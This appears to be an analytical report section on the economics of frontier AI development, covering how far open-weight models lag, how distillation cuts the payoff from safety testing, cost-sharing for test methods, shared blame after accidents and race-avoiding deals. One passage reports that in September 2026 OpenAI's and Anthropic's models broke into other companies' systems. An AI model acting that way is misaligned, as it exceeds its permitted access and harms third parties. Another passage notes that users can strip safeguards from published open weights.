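Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag gives a rough idea of how long an American developer's lead lasts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how long ago a closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking ability, as does an Epoch AI comparison that Mantell and Stewart summarise.

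| Source | What it compares | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, American open-weight models only | 177 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |

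These estimates compare publicly available models. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka points out, so the lag behind their best internal models could be longer. Some of the cybersecurity scores also come from only a few tests.

### How copying changes the cost of delay

Copying makes it less profitable to be first. By Mozilla's figures, the best open-weight model is only slightly behind the leading closed model on a general index and costs 60% as much to use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that two recent Chinese models can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. It also reports fears that customers will come to see models as interchangeable, which would be disastrous for the leaders' profit margins.

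In a model of a race between developers, a smaller prize gives them less reason to hurry. Distillation also affects this incentive, because a rival can't start copying an AI model's answers until it has access to the model. Suppose a new AI model earns an extra $100 million a month until a rival matches it. Matching it would take the rival six months of its own research, but only three months from release if it can distil the model.

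| Delay for testing | Extra profit if the rival relies on its own research | Extra profit if the rival can also distil |
|---|---|---|
| None | $600m | $300m |
| 1 month | $500m | $300m |
| 3 months | $300m | $300m |
| 4 months | $200m | $200m |

Each month of testing costs the developer $100 million without distillation, but with distillation the first three months cost almost nothing, because the developer earns the same $300 million slightly later. This advantage disappears if another frontier developer is about to release its own similar model, and it is smaller if the knowledge leaks before release, for example when researchers change jobs.

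Copying also has drawbacks for safety. In the example, it halves what a model released immediately can earn, so a $30 million set of tests takes 10% of the extra profit instead of 5%. A developer with only three months to recover its costs is under pressure to sign up customers quickly and start work on the next model sooner. It also has less future profit to lose if an accident drives its customers away.

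The copy may end up with less careful people. A student model learns from its teacher's answers but doesn't get the separate filters that block dangerous requests. AISI warns that if the student's developer publishes the weights, users can remove any remaining safeguards and nobody can recall the model. Suppose an open-weight copy would do $20 million of harm a month. By releasing its model at once, the developer in the example lets the copy appear three months earlier, which adds $60 million of harm. Each month of delay, up to three, would avoid $20 million of that harm. The developer has little reason to count this benefit, because it is unlikely to pay for harm done with someone else's model.

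Efforts to prevent copying could make outside testing harder. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Independent safety testers also send many unusual prompts, so a developer that mistook them for distillers would give them misleading results.

Distillation could also cause different developers' models to share flaws, which makes a race more likely in Choi and colleagues' model.

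### Tests and fixes that rivals can copy

A developer that works out a better way to test models pays the whole cost, while its rivals may get much of the benefit. Trout argues that safety research is especially likely to suffer from this problem because much of the cost comes at the start and the results are ideas, which spread easily. The problem is worst for exploratory work. Small improvements to established training methods are a safer investment because a developer can use them in its next product.

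Suppose a new test method would cost $10 million to develop and save each of five developers $4 million. A developer that paid for it alone would lose $6 million, so none will. Yet together the five would save $20 million, which is $10 million more than the method costs.

| Arrangement | Developer that creates the method | Each of the other four | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody develops it | $0 | $0 | $0 |
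| One develops it and gives it away | −$6m | +$4m | +$10m |
| One develops it and charges the others $2m each | +$2m | +$2m | +$10m |
| All five share the cost through a joint body | +$2m | +$2m | +$10m |
| One keeps it secret and takes $7m of profit from its rivals | +$1m | −$1.75m | −$6m |

A licence fee works if the inventor can stop others from using the method without paying. That may be difficult, because a rival will want to know how a test works before buying it, and may then be able to copy it. A fee can also exclude a small developer. If a sixth company would save only $1 million by using the method, it wouldn't pay a $2 million fee, even though letting it use the method would cost nothing.

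A joint body avoids this problem but has to persuade developers to join. If one of the five stayed out and still got the method, it would gain $4 million, while the other four would each pay $2.5 million and gain a net $1.5 million. With only two members, each would pay $5 million and lose $1 million. The body could prevent this by starting work only once all five had agreed to pay, so that a developer that refused would get nothing.

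A public institute could pay the $10 million from taxes and give the method to everyone. The developers would gain $20 million, so the government might recover the cost by charging each of them $2 million. An institute can also count benefits to the public. If the method saved each developer only $1 million but spared everyone else $10 million of harm, the developers together wouldn't pay for it, but an institute should. The institute would still need to know which methods were worth developing, which would probably require access to the companies' models.

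A faster test doesn't guarantee more testing. A developer that can get the same assurance in half the time may use the time it saves to look for more problems, or it may release the model sooner. Its choice depends on the same incentives as before.

### When secrecy pays

The last row of the table shows how secrecy can encourage a developer to invest in safety. The inventor makes a small profit because customers prefer its model. But the other developers can't use the method, and most of the inventor's gain comes from them. The table leaves out any benefit customers may get from a better product.

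Developers are most likely to keep safety research secret when it also makes their models more useful. Trout's example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. A company that solved this problem would have a large competitive advantage, so developers have a strong reason to work on it, but also to keep any solution to themselves. Work on preventing rare catastrophes gives them no clear advantage, so they have less reason to keep it secret, but also less reason to do it.

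Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. When the examples of safety research included more everyday problems, such as biased decisions, fewer experts said it should have "much more" priority. This suggests they considered catastrophic risks particularly neglected, though the survey only measures opinion.

### What developers share

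Much of the organised sharing goes through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. Felstead listed its members in 2025 as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's AI Safety Fund supports independent research, and in March 2025 the Forum announced a voluntary agreement among its members to share information. Few details of how the agreement works are public, so it is hard to judge how much useful information the companies share.

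Developers can also work together directly. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a pilot. Felstead suggests that such tests could reveal problems that one company would miss. Felstead also suggests that developers could report accidents and near misses to each other, pool compute for safety work, or build models together for use in tests. Pooled compute would particularly help smaller developers.

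Sharing information is easier when it protects the companies' own profits. The NSA, CISA and FBI want American developers to compare records of suspicious accounts, because a distiller can spread its questions across several companies. Each developer benefits directly if this makes its own model harder to copy. But a developer that tells its rivals about a new jailbreak may gain only the hope that they will do the same next time.

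Sharing test results can also prevent a mistake that is likely when many developers decide separately. Trout describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which one well-meaning developer misjudges a danger and goes ahead alone. If each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous kind of model is safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one will release it. If one developer makes this mistake, more testing by the other four won't stop the release unless it learns what they found.

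### A disaster that harms every developer

Some accidents would damage other developers directly. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper on technology races, mentions the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems briefly wiped out more than $1 trillion of wealth. Gan assumes a far worse case, in which a catastrophe at one developer ruins every developer.

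If a disaster caused by one AI developer would ruin the whole industry, each developer's carelessness gives the others less reason to be careful. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could lower its own chance of causing such a disaster from 2% to 1%. If its rivals were perfectly safe, that reduction would be worth $1 billion to its owners. If a rival had an independent 40% chance of ruining the industry, the reduction would be worth only $600 million, because in 40% of cases the company would be ruined anyway. If the safety work cost $800 million, the company would do it only if its rivals were safe enough.

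When one developer becomes safer, the others have more to gain from their own tests. A shared minimum standard could therefore lead some developers to do more than it requires. But a developer may also rely too much on its rivals. For example, it might do less research of its own if it could use their published fixes.

### Who gets the blame

An accident at one AI developer can drive customers away from the others or lead to new rules, even if it does the others no direct damage. Trout explains that customers can judge an industry's reputation more easily than the safety of one company's product. A careless company therefore benefits from its rivals' good reputation, and its accidents harm those rivals.

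Nuclear power is Trout's main example. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. In the United States, a public and regulatory backlash after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 reduced the industry's profits and slowed its growth. The American operators realised that any one of them could ruin the rest, and created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and spread good practice. An insurer owned by the operators covers only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. Trout considers the result unusually effective self-regulation.

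Since 1975, US law had required nuclear operators to share the largest costs of an accident at any plant, but this alone did not lead them to create their joint institute. They did so only after an accident happened. The institute also depends on a government regulator that can take away a plant's licence. Shared blame can even encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

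Nuclear power is an imperfect comparison for AI because nuclear operators were mostly regional utilities that didn't compete for the same customers. AI developers do, so a rival's accident can bring them business. For example, if five developers each sold $20 billion a year and an accident cost one of them half its sales, the other four could gain up to $10 billion a year between them.

| What customers do | Developer at fault | Its four rivals together | All five |
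|---|---|---|---|
| Move 80% of the lost sales to the rivals | −$10bn | +$8bn | −$2bn |
| Stop using AI, and also cut the rivals' sales by 10% | −$10bn | −$8bn | −$18bn |
| Move 80% of the lost sales, but distrust cuts the rivals' existing sales by 10% | −$10bn | $0 | −$10bn |

If most customers switch to rivals, the developer at fault loses five times as much as the industry does. It has a strong reason to test, but its rivals gain from the accident and have little reason to help prevent it. If customers lose trust in AI altogether, the developer bears only a little over half of the industry's loss, so it tests less than would be best for the industry. Its rivals then have good reason to share their safety knowledge. The table leaves out the victims' losses, and counting them would make more testing worthwhile in every case.

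Customers probably switch developers more often after everyday faults, such as an agent deleting their files, because they can tell whose model failed. A catastrophe is more likely to lead to rules for all developers. There were signs of this in September 2026. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other companies' systems, but the White House accord also committed Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to safety controls and audits, as Gan notes. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum could become something like the nuclear institute but has a very long way to go.

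### Sharing discoveries to stop a race

A leader could persuade a rival not to race by offering to share knowledge. Stafford and Trager model two states competing to develop transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive advantage. Each state gradually builds up knowledge, but some new technologies turn out to harm both states when either uses them. The leader offers to share some of its other discoveries if the other state stops pursuing the most dangerous technology.

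Paying the follower might not work. If the leader promised regular payments, it would have no reason to keep paying once the follower was too far behind to catch up. The follower would foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at once, the follower could take the money and go on racing. If the leader shares discoveries instead, the follower stays close enough to rejoin the race, so the leader still has a reason to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager find that such a deal can work even if neither side can perfectly check what the other is doing.

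Whether the leader and the follower can agree depends on the gap between them. If small advances bring little benefit, a follower that is far behind may agree to stay out. If small advances are valuable and winning matters a great deal, the leader will offer a deal only if the follower is close enough to threaten it. The gap can also be too small for them to agree.

Stafford and Trager's model doesn't include spending on safety, but they expect that a deal between the leader and the follower would reduce the pressure to cut corners. It would also avoid duplicated research and give the follower technology that the leader had already tested. In Gan's model, by contrast, full publication slows the race because nobody can get ahead.

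The precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries help with civilian nuclear power if they give up nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps share the technology. Stafford and Trager report that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have done so. They think the offer of help influenced Egypt and Ukraine, though they accept that military alliances also discouraged countries from building weapons. Some critics worry that this help with civilian nuclear power has spread knowledge useful for making weapons.

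The same risk may be greater with AI, because harmless discoveries are hard to separate from dangerous ones. A method that makes a model better at writing software may also make it better at breaking into computer systems. The follower could accept the shared knowledge, continue its own work in secret and end up closer to the dangerous technology than before. Sharing only older discoveries would reduce this risk but make the deal less attractive.

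Companies, unlike states, could sign a contract that a court might enforce, but an agreement between competitors to stay out of part of a market could break antitrust law.

Distillation also weakens the leader's bargaining position, because the follower already gets some of the leader's knowledge without promising anything. Suppose racing is worth $4 billion more to the follower than staying out, and the leader offers it discoveries worth $5 billion to stay out. The follower accepts. But if it can get $3 billion of that value through distillation whether or not it races, the offer adds only $2 billion, and the follower keeps racing. To prevent this, the leader would have to share more than $2 billion worth of additional knowledge, which could bring the follower closer to the technology it is supposed to give up.
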